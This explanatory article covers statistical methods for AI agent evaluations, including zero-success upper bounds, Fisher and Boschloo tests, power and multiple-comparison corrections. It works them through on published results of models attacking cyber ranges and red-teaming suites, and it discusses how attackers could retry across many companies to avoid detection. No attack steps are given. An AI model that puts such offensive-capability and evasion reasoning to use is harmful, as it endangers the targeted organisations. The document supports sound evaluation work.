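On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, Irregular found that Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10 scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. Sol had earlier solved 7 of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once, with an average success rate of 28%. Taking 64% as Sol's chance of completing an attack would overestimate it by more than a factor of two. The "at least once" figure is still useful to defenders who want to know which attacks have become possible, but they need the number of attempts to interpret the scenarios a model did not solve.

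### The upper limit after no success

Irregular also reports that neither Astra nor Sol solved any "Elite" challenge, the hardest level of a benchmark that uses real software and hardware. Zero successes never rule out a positive success probability, but more failed attempts put a tighter upper bound on it.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

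(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the exact Clopper–Pearson limit for zero successes.

A simpler formula works for long series of attempts. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical studies that recorded no adverse events. The rule gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula, so it is safe to use, but with ten attempts or fewer the exact bound is noticeably tighter.

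| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

At 95% confidence, five failures in five attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, and ten failures in ten attempts with a rate as high as 26%. Getting this upper limit below 5% takes 59 attempts without a success, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 attempts would cost about $10,000 and 299 about $50,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because failed attempts often use up their whole budget.

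An evaluator who plans to tolerate one success needs 93 attempts instead of 59 to keep the upper limit on the success probability below 5%. That plan makes sense for testing whether the probability is low, but a single success is enough to show that the model can do the task at all.

The same formula gives a lower limit on reliability when every attempt succeeds. After n successes in n attempts, the one-sided limit is 0.05^(1/n), so 12 out of 12 gives 78%. An evaluator needs 59 straight successes to show that a model succeeds more than 95% of the time.

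The formula behind the 26% upper limit uses only the number of failures, so ten failures give the same limit whether the agent stalled at the first step every time or always failed at the last. That limit may seem too high for an agent that never got past the first step. Evaluators have good reason to worry less about such an agent, but that judgement depends on the records of the attempts and on assumptions about how quickly the agent could get past the obstacle.

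### Why a low success probability can matter

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

| Success probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

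At $168 per attempt, an attacker with a 1% chance of success would spend an average of about $16,800 per success. That is a small sum for a criminal group that expects to extort a large company.

An evaluator also needs more evidence when an attacker can retry. After n attempts without a success, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). If the attacker gets as many attempts as the evaluator ran, this limit is 95%, so ten failures in the laboratory cannot rule out that an attacker is almost certain to succeed within ten attempts. To keep the limit below 5%, the evaluator has to run about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker gets, all without a success. For an attacker who gets ten, that is about 584.

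One objection is that real attackers can't keep retrying undetected and without penalty. In AISI's tests, every attempt starts afresh, and AISI warned in April and again in July that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. Thesis9 notes that the Zero Energy test also could not establish whether a model would avoid detection on a live network.

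A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that after each failed attempt the defenders detect the attacker with probability d and shut the attack down for good. The attacker's overall chance of success S then satisfies

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

S = p / (p + d − pd)

If p is 1% and d is 10%, S is 9%, no matter how many times the attacker is willing to retry. If d is 50%, S is 2%. The objection is therefore largely correct for a single well-monitored target, where 63% is far too high an estimate of the danger.

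It is weaker against an attacker who doesn't care which company they breach. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, a group that tries once at each of 100 companies has the same 63% chance of at least one success, provided that the companies don't warn each other in time. Failures at different companies may also be closer to independent than repeated failures at one company. If a model has a 1% success rate because it always breaks into one network in a hundred and never into the others, retrying a network after a failure is pointless, but moving on to other networks works.

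Attackers can also make many of their failed attempts without alerting anyone, by installing widely used software on their own machines and attacking it until something works. Irregular describes GPT-6 Astra doing something similar on a mobile phone, where the model tested its exploit on its own application databases before using it on the target message. An attacker can therefore retry many times without being detected while developing an exploit, but only a few times once inside a monitored network.

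### GPT-5.6 Sol and Cooling Tower

The upper limit on GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Zero Energy depends on how many failed attempts AISI's result is based on. If Sol had twelve, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, the limit is 22%. If it had five, the limit is 45%, and if it had three, 63%. Even a 22% success rate would be alarming for an unaided attack on a hardened network. The failures support the claim that Sol does not solve the range reliably under those conditions, but it may still be able to solve it.

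The other models' successes make Sol's failures more informative. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a run of the same test on a model known to have the ability. Without one, a failure may mean that the test is broken or that no agent could pass it within the budget. The two Astra models' successes show that Zero Energy can be solved within the budget. The control is imperfect because prompts and tools that suit Astra may not suit Sol.

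Cooling Tower had no such control in April, because no model completed it until May, when the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI did point out that the model in April got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. But "did not complete it in n attempts" would have been more accurate than AISI's "could not".

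The change may not reflect a large jump in ability. Suppose AISI made ten attempts in April, the number it used on The Last Ones. A model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten 20% of the time and succeed at least three times 18% of the time, so neither result would be surprising on its own. The new checkpoint may well have been better, as its other results suggest, but April's failures could not have ruled out that the earlier model could already solve the range occasionally.

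### Limiting one model's rate and comparing two

An upper limit applies to one model, but many safety reports claim an improvement over an earlier model. Kaur examines how much more evidence that comparison needs. The paper looks at eight existing test suites for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Each prompt counts as an attempt, and each harmful response counts as a success for the tester.

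For the comparison, Kaur assumed that the older model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and the newer one to 0.5%. Kaur then simulated 8,000 pairs of results for each suite size to estimate the power of a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table shows these power estimates beside the upper limit on a single model's harmful response rate when the same number of prompts produces no harmful responses.

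| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper limit after no harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 0.14% |

If no AdvBench prompts succeed against a model, that is good evidence that its success rate on prompts of that kind is below 1%. But a comparison of two models on the same suite would miss a drop from 1% to 0.5% more than three times in four. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Putting the upper 95% confidence limit for one model below 1% takes only 299 prompts if none succeed.

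The comparison is harder because both counts vary by chance. With 520 prompts, the older model gives 5.2 harmful responses on average and the newer one gives 2.6. The difference of 2.6 is smaller than its standard deviation of 2.8. With 3,679 prompts, the averages are about 37 and 18, and the difference is two and a half standard deviations.

Kaur's power figures depend only on the number of prompts and the assumed rates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. XSTest uses safe prompts to measure whether models refuse too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges that putting them on one scale is a simplification. The calculations also assume that prompts are independent, but many suites contain variations on the same few templates.

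Even putting an upper bound on one model's harm rate becomes impractical when the harm is rare. If a model responds harmfully to one prompt in a thousand, AdvBench's 520 prompts will produce no harmful responses 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's odds from a given harm rate toward half that rate. With 520 prompts, the odds shift by a factor of 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

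The same calculation for ten failed attempts on a cyber range gives a factor of 7 in favour of a 15% success probability over 30%, but only 1.05 in favour of 0.5% over 1%. Ten attempts can help distinguish a model that often succeeds from one that seldom does, but they provide almost no information about success probabilities around 1%. Kaur concludes that, for sufficiently rare harms, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. With a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate once the higher one is below about 1.4 in 100,000. With a ceiling of 100 attempts, which is ambitious for a cyber range, the threshold is about 1.4%.

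## Testing whether one model succeeds more often than another

Chance affects both models' success counts, so one model can succeed more often even when both have the same success probability. A test of difference measures how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if the two probabilities were equal. When two models attempt the same task a few times each, the usual choice is Fisher's exact test, which requires only counting.

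### Fisher's exact test on 3 of 10 against 2 of 10

In AISI's first published counts on The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Together, they succeeded in 5 of 20. If the two models have the same success probability, each of the C(20, 5) = 15,504 possible sets of 5 successful attempts was equally likely.

To give Mythos exactly a successes, a of the 5 must fall among its ten attempts and the other 5 − a among GPT-5.5's ten. The chance of that split is

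P(a) = C(10, a) × C(10, 5 − a) / C(20, 5)

| Mythos successes | GPT-5.5 successes | Number of ways | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 252 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 2,100 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 5,400 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 2 | 5,400 | 34.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 2,100 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 252 | 1.6% |

The two-sided p-value is the total probability of every split that is no more likely than the observed one. Five successes can't be divided between two models more evenly than three against two, so this split is tied for the most likely. The total therefore includes every possible split, and the p-value is 1.0, the highest possible.

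The same method applies to the other published counts. In May, the newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, the same as the older checkpoint in April. Nine successes can fall among 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, and 62,120 of these split the successes between the two sets of 10 attempts at least as unevenly as 6 to 3, so the p-value is 0.37. Even a doubled pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint beats either GPT-5.5 or its own predecessor on this range.

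In April, AISI also gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten attempts, none of which succeeded. Three successes can fall among 20 attempts in 1,140 ways, and one model gets all three in 240 of them, so the p-value for 3 against 0 is 0.21. The completions showed that Mythos could complete the range, but did not by themselves show that it did so more often than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 also had no successes in ten attempts. Adding those attempts to Opus 4.6's gives 3 of 10 against 0 of 20 and a p-value of 0.03, which is evidence that Mythos outperforms the two older models taken together. An evaluator would need to choose that grouping before seeing the results.

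On Zero Energy, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The number of attempts Sol made is missing, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

| Sol's attempts, all failed | p-value against 12 of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.002 |
| 12 | less than 0.000001 |

A comparison can be conclusive even when the estimate for one of the models is very imprecise. Three failures by Sol would be enough to rule out chance as a reasonable explanation, but its success probability could still be anywhere up to 63%.

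### The smallest gap that can reach 5%

Some comparisons have too few attempts for any result to reach the 5% level. If two models have three attempts each and one succeeds every time while the other always fails, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four attempts each, it is 2/70, or 0.03. A two-sided test with equal numbers of attempts needs at least four per model, and with four, only this most extreme result is significant.

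With ten attempts per model, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.03 for 5 successes against 0, and 0.09 for 4 against 0. It cannot find a significant difference if the two models have fewer than five successes in total. The gap must be wider when neither model has 0 or 10 successes. For example, if one model succeeds twice, the other must succeed at least eight times for the difference to be significant.

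An evaluator who decided in advance to look only for an increase could use a one-sided test, which counts only the splits that favour the new model. This halves the p-values here, to 0.18 for 6 against 3 and 0.11 for 3 against 0, but both are still above 0.05.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Two models' success rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the overlap check that readers often use can miss a difference. For example, the exact intervals for 5 of 10 and 0 of 10 successes are 19% to 81% and 0% to 31%. They overlap by 12 points, but the difference is significant under Fisher's test.

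The overlap rule is too strict because it assumes that both estimates are wrong by a lot at the same time, in opposite directions. Independent errors seldom line up like that. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, the variances of two independent estimates add, so the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If both standard errors equal s, the standard error of the difference is 1.41s, so a difference of 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.8s, is significant at the 5% level. The two 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9s apart, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. Intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a real difference, but overlapping intervals don't rule one out.

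The better check is to compute a single confidence interval for the difference between the two success rates. The difference is significant if that interval excludes zero. If one model succeeds in 12 of 12 trials and the other in 0 of 3, the normal approximation would again give an interval of zero width.

Robert Newcombe's method of 1998 avoids this by combining the two models' Wilson intervals. Let r₁ and r₂ be the pass rates, and let l and u be the lower and upper Wilson limits for each model. The limits for the difference are

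lower = (r₁ − r₂) − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)²)

upper = (r₁ − r₂) + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)²)

The Wilson interval is 10.8% to 60.3% for Mythos's 3 of 10 and 5.7% to 51.0% for GPT-5.5's 2 of 10. The lower limit for the difference is 10 − √(19.2² + 31.0²) = −26 points, and the upper limit is 10 + √(30.3² + 14.3²) = +44 points. Mythos could be anywhere from 26 points worse than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones to 44 points better. The p-value of 1.0 does not show this range, so a comparison should report an interval as well as a test.

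### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

Fisher's test takes the total number of successes as given, although no evaluator fixes that total in advance. This removes the unknown success probability from the calculation, but it also leaves very few possible p-values. With ten attempts per model and five successes in total, for example, the only possible p-values are 1.0, 0.30 and 0.03, so a test at the 5% level has only a 3% chance of a false positive, meaning that it declares a difference between identical models. With fewer than five successes, it never declares a difference. Over all possible totals, the chance of a false positive with ten attempts per model is at most 1.3%, whatever the models' shared success probability. An evaluator willing to accept a 5% chance therefore loses sensitivity unnecessarily.

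George Barnard proposed an alternative in 1945 that lets the total vary. The analyst assumes that both models have the same success probability p and calculates the chance of each of the 121 possible pairs of counts, from 0 and 0 to 10 and 10. The sum of the chances of all pairs at least as extreme as the observed one is the p-value for that p. The analyst repeats this for every p between 0 and 1 and reports the largest p-value, which is valid whatever the true probability is.

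Barnard's approach requires a way to rank pairs of counts from least to most extreme. Software commonly ranks them by the difference in pass rates divided by its standard error. In 1970, R. D. Boschloo suggested ranking them by the p-value from Fisher's test. Boschloo's test detects every difference that Fisher's does, and some others, while keeping the false-alarm rate below the chosen level.

The table applies both tests to real and hypothetical counts. The two-sided Boschloo p-values are twice the one-sided ones.

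| Counts | Difference in points (Newcombe 95% interval) | Fisher | Boschloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 against 2 of 10 | +10 (−26 to +44) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 | +30 (−12 to +60) | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 | +30 (−4 to +60) | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 4 of 10 against 0 of 10 | +40 (+4 to +69) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 of 10 against 0 of 10 | +50 (+12 to +76) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 12 of 12 against 0 of 3 | +100 (+39 to +100) | 0.002 | 0.001 |

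Using Boschloo's test instead of Fisher's doesn't change which of AISI's comparisons are significant. In hypothetical results with ten attempts per model, the better model usually needs one fewer success for a significant difference under Boschloo's test. It needs 4 successes rather than 5 if the other model has none, 6 rather than 7 if the other has one, and 7 rather than 8 if the other has two.

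Boschloo's test, which standard statistical software includes, is the better choice for an evaluator who has paid for twenty long attempts and wants a known limit on false alarms. Defenders of Fisher's test argue that fixing the total number of successes loses little information, because the total is almost no help in telling which model is better, and that a p-value should depend only on the total that occurred. That is a reasonable view of what a p-value means. The evaluator has to choose a test before seeing the results, because the limit on false alarms no longer holds if they try both and report the smaller p-value.

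Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, made that choice in advance. They plan 20,400 trials to find out when coding agents open a relevant "skill", a file with instructions for a type of task. They give most conditions ten trials and compare them using Boschloo's test. They note that two conditions with ten trials each can differ significantly only if their rates are at least 40 percentage points apart.

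### How many attempts a difference takes

An evaluator can estimate the required number of attempts before testing. If the two true success probabilities are p₁ and p₂, with average m, the number of attempts per model for 80% power in a two-sided test at 5% is about

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For success rates of 60% and 30%, m is 45%. The first term in the brackets is then 1.38 and the second is 0.56. The square of their sum is 3.78, and dividing that by 0.3² gives 42 attempts per model.

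The next table also gives the exact power of a comparison with ten attempts per model. This power is the total probability of all pairs of success counts that differ significantly.

| True success probabilities | Attempts per model for 80% power | Power with ten each, Fisher | Power with ten each, Boschloo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 293 | 2% | 6% |
| 30% and 10% | 62 | 6% | 14% |
| 60% and 30% | 42 | 12% | 25% |
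| 80% and 20% | 10 | 64% | 81% |
| 90% and 10% | 5 | 96% | 99% |

Ten attempts per model are enough to tell a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails. But if the true success rates are 30% and 20%, Fisher's exact test would miss the difference 49 times in 50. If the newer Mythos checkpoint really succeeds 60% of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts each had at best a one-in-four chance of showing the difference.

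The formula relies on the normal approximation and slightly underestimates the number of attempts an exact test needs. A common correction for Fisher's test raises 293 to about 313, 42 to about 49 and 5 to 7. Boschloo's test needs a smaller correction. For 50% against 25%, the formula gives 58 attempts, and Lee and colleagues calculate 60 for Boschloo's test. They calculate that its power is 18% with ten attempts per model.

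At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 42 attempts by each of two models would cost about $14,000 and 293 by each about $98,000. Few decisions about safeguards would justify the second sum, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time can carry out the attack just as one that succeeds 30% of the time can. (Averaging over many tasks can reveal smaller differences, but it answers a broader question.)

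Dividing attempts unevenly between two models can reduce the number of new attempts needed. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, so if an older model has already made 60 attempts, ten attempts by a new model give the same precision as about 17 attempts by each model. Lee and colleagues test several of their hypotheses this way, comparing ten trials per condition with a shared baseline of 60. Even an unlimited number of attempts by the old model would only halve the variance compared with equal numbers of attempts by both. The range, token budget and prompts also need to be the same for both sets of attempts.

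Low power leads to missed differences and also to exaggerated ones. With ten attempts per model, Fisher's test finds a significant difference only when the pass rates are at least 50 points apart. If the true probabilities are 30% and 20%, any significant result will overstate the gap at least fivefold, and about one in twenty significant results will favour the wrong model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Card and colleagues that found the same exaggeration in language-processing research when comparisons used too little data. A surprising gap from a short series is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow when someone repeats the test.

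### Steps, time and cost

A more detailed score, such as the number of steps completed, can reveal differences that pass-or-fail results miss. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on The Last Ones, against 16 for Opus 4.6. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), recommends comparing such averages with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between them by its standard error and does not assume that both agents' scores vary equally. The paper also recommends reporting an effect size such as Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical standard deviation, because even a large effect may not be statistically significant when there are few runs.

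AISI published the averages and the range from the worst to the best attempt, but not the standard deviations, which a t-test requires. Three of Mythos's attempts reached step 32 and the other seven averaged about 18, so its standard deviation was at least 7 steps. If both models had a standard deviation of 7 steps, the t-test would give a p-value of about 0.07, and Cohen's d would be about 0.9, which is conventionally considered large. If Opus 4.6 was more consistent, the p-value could fall below 0.05.

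That is lower than the 0.21 from Fisher's test on completions, mostly because Fisher's test is conservative. Roughly 21 attempts per model would give 80% power with either measure, assuming true completion rates of 30% and 0% and a step difference of 6. Counting steps adds little here because the three complete successes account for most of the difference in averages. It helps much more when neither model finishes. For example, the older models all scored zero on The Last Ones under pass-or-fail scoring, but their step counts can still separate them.

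Counting the dependent steps as separate trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is. Each model would have 320 trials, and a test comparing 220 completed steps with 160 would give a p-value of about one in a million.

Progress scores also depend on how the evaluator divides up the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones, with five attempts per model. A model that gets quickly through the many small early steps may score higher on one scale than on the other. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no ready-made list of steps to score. On a range with a planted route, an agent that succeeds by finding a shortcut could complete fewer of the listed steps than an agent that fails.

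The greater difficulty is that partial progress may not reflect the danger. Six more steps inside a network matter a great deal if they include stealing an administrator's password, but very little if they only map more machines. In April, for example, a progress score on Cooling Tower would have measured Mythos's skill on the ordinary IT sections, not on industrial equipment. Evaluators should keep completion as the main result for claims about harm and use progress to explain why a model failed or how close it came.

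When both models succeed in every attempt, they can be compared only on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, so Fisher's p-value is 1.0. But the median time and cost that Constantin reports for GPT-6.2 Astra are both well under half those for GPT-6 Astra. These differences matter because an attacker using the newer model could afford more attempts and would give defenders less time to react.

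The two medians do not show how much the individual times overlap. With all 23 times, an evaluator could use the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every attempt by one model with every attempt by the other and counts how often the first is faster. Twelve attempts by one model and eleven by the other make 132 pairs, and the difference is significant at the 5% level if one model is faster in at least about three-quarters of them. That seems likely because the medians are so far apart, but readers cannot check unless AISI publishes the times.

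Interrupted attempts, such as GPT-6 Astra's twelfth, complicate such a comparison. A slow attempt is exposed to faults for longer than a quick one, so leaving out interrupted attempts can make a slow model look faster. Leaving out failures has a similar effect if a model fails the hard cases. The Mann–Whitney test can include failures by ranking them behind every success.

### When only the most striking gap is reported

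A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison chosen in advance. AISI's April chart for The Last Ones covers nine models, which makes 36 possible pairs. Suppose nine identical models made ten attempts each, with a 30% chance of success on every attempt. The best would beat the worst by at least four successes 72% of the time and by at least five 38% of the time. At least one pair would be "significant" in 22% of such exercises under Fisher's test and in 43% under Boschloo's, which is less conservative. A reader who sees only the most extreme pair, such as 5 of 10 against 0 of 10, cannot tell that it is the largest of 36 gaps.

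The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of any false finding by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 36 pairs, each p-value has to be below 0.0014. With ten attempts per model, 8 successes against 0 would meet that threshold, but 7 against 0 would not. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 5% × k/m, and accepts every result up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its threshold.

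With small samples, there may be no significant differences after either correction. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play video games, compared models with 697 Fisher tests, with five attempts per model in each setting. No difference remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Five wins against none give a p-value of 0.008, so at least 111 of the 697 pairs would have needed that result for any of them to be significant. Under Bonferroni, a pair would need nine wins in nine attempts against none in nine.

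*GVGAI-LLM* argues that the gaps are still meaningful, partly because the Wilson intervals of the best and worst models on the same game do not overlap. But those intervals are not corrected for the number of comparisons either. With five attempts per model, they separate when one model succeeds every time and the other never does, which is the same result that gives the uncorrected p-value of 0.008, so they are not independent support. More tasks do not necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that no difference between agents on 65 tasks from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, survived the same correction.

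Correcting for every possible pair is often unnecessary because an evaluator usually has one main question, such as whether the new model completes the range more often than the previous best. An evaluator who names that comparison and its outcome measure before testing can use the full 5% significance threshold for it. Naming the measure matters because comparing the same two models on completions, steps, time and cost gives four chances to find a striking gap. The evaluator can still report the other comparisons, either with a correction or as hypotheses for a later test.

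Lee and colleagues use a different safeguard for a study with hundreds of comparisons. They count one of their hypotheses as supported for a given combination of task type and agent only if at least 3 of 15 comparisons are significant, which would happen by chance at most 4.7% of the time. They will apply this criterion to 32 such combinations and report how many meet it, alongside the 1.5 expected by chance.

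Publishing all the gaps also lets readers judge the largest one against the others. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, its benchmark of attacks on real software and hardware. From Sol to Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, and stayed at zero on Elite. A reader who saw only the Easy result might conclude that Astra succeeds more than four times as often as Sol, but on Medium and Hard challenges it succeeds about twice as often.

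## Many attempts at one task and a few attempts at many tasks

GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber depended on the difficulty of the tasks, but a cyber range such as The Last Ones is a single task. Ten attempts at it estimate how often a model captures that network, and a thousand attempts would estimate the same rate more precisely. Even a thousand attempts could not show that one model is better than another at attacking company networks in general, because this network may happen to suit one of them. Showing that requires a sample of tasks, and the number of tasks usually limits the precision of the comparison more than the number of attempts does.

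### Variance between tasks and within them

Suppose an evaluator draws T tasks at random from all tasks of some kind and gives a model m attempts at each. The average pass rate varies for two reasons. Another draw might have contained easier or harder tasks, and the model might have had different luck on the same tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of the average as the sum of the two effects:

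Var(average pass rate) = B/T + W/(T × m)

B is the variance of the model's success probability across tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a single attempt at a task with success probability p. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

The share of the total variance that lies between tasks is the intraclass correlation:

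ρ = B/(B + W)

It is 0 if every task is equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model solves some tasks every time and the others never. A model that succeeds 85% of the time on half the tasks and 15% of the time on the other half has a ρ of 0.49. Substituting ρ into the variance gives

Var(average pass rate) = (B + W)/(T × m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that T × m attempts would have if each were at a different task. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. The term comes from survey research, where interviewing ten members of one household provides less information about a country than interviewing one member of each of ten households. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

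With 5 tasks, 10 attempts at each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 50 attempts therefore give as much information about tasks of this kind as about 9 independent attempts (50/5.5). The next table shows other ways to divide the same 50 attempts.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Design effect | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.5 | 9 |
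| 10 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| 25 | 2 | 1.5 | 33 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

Even an unlimited number of attempts at the 5 tasks would give an estimate only as precise as one from 10 independent attempts. With a single task, the evaluator can't estimate B, so the results don't show how far they might be from the average over other tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated a model making 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with its success probability on each task drawn evenly between 0% and 100%. Its average pass rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for tasks of this kind is 7.3 points, almost three times as large.

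The standard error of 2.5 points is also wrong for someone who cares only about those 20 tasks. The B term then drops out, because they are not generalising to other tasks, and the standard error is 2.0 points. The same data therefore give an estimate of 48%, plus or minus 4 points, for the model's average on these tasks, and 48%, plus or minus 14 points, for its average on tasks like them.

The wider margin is still valid only if the evaluator drew the tasks at random. Evaluators choose tasks deliberately, often because they are interesting or easy to score, and Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

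Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* introduced many AI researchers to the clustered standard error, a practical version of this correction. Miller's typical case was questions about the same passage of text, but the method also works for repeated attempts at the same task. When every task has the same number of attempts, the analyst calculates each task's pass rate, squares its distance from the average pass rate, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks, T. Bowyer and colleagues have since found that the resulting intervals are too narrow when there are few tasks. A standard fix is to replace the multiplier 1.96 with a value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.78 for five tasks. Milletarì and Kundu extend the calculation to grouped tasks, such as banking tasks and retail tasks, and to measures like pass@k.

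### How strongly attempts at one task agree

The value of repeated attempts depends on ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ for agents on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and on FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Most models attempted each question 64 times, in GAIA's validation set and in a random sample of 50 of the 824 FRAMES questions.

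The intraclass correlation (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES and between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with web search on GAIA's hardest level, where 6.6% of its attempts were correct. GPT-5 with web search was correct on 44.2% of attempts at that level, with a ρ of 0.63. Ten attempts at one task give as much information as 2.7 independent attempts when ρ is 0.30, and as much as 1.3 when ρ is 0.77.

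The measure ρ is more useful for planning a test than for grading an agent. Mustahsan and colleagues read a high ρ as a sign of a consistent agent and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if ρ rises too, but that rule is too strict. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a ρ of 0, because its tasks do not differ in difficulty. It is still more dependable than an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, which has a ρ of 1.

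Mustahsan and colleagues point out that a fixed number of attempts gives the most precise average when spread over as many tasks as possible. They compare 4 attempts at each of 100 tasks with 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, the 100-task plan has a 68% lower standard error. That variance ratio corresponds to a ρ of 0.83, which is higher than any value they report for GAIA or FRAMES, but the standard error would still be 65% lower with a ρ of 0.5.

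Their advice assumes that another task costs nothing. A cyber range is expensive to build, and survey statisticians have a formula for such cases. For a given budget, the best number of attempts per task is

m = √[(cost of a task / cost of an attempt) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

With a ρ of 0.5, an evaluator who pays 100 times as much for a new task as for an attempt should make 10 attempts at each task. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, which must have cost more than 100 times the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt cost. If AISI used the range for only one model, the formula would therefore give more than 10 attempts. Reusing it for many models spreads the building cost and lowers the best number of attempts.

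The formula is for estimating an average. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can ever capture one particular network still needs many attempts at that network.

### Repeating a whole benchmark

Running an agent several times on the same benchmark reduces the effect of luck on its score for those tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured this effect with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. The researchers ran three open models in two agent programs at two temperature settings, and each of these 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times.

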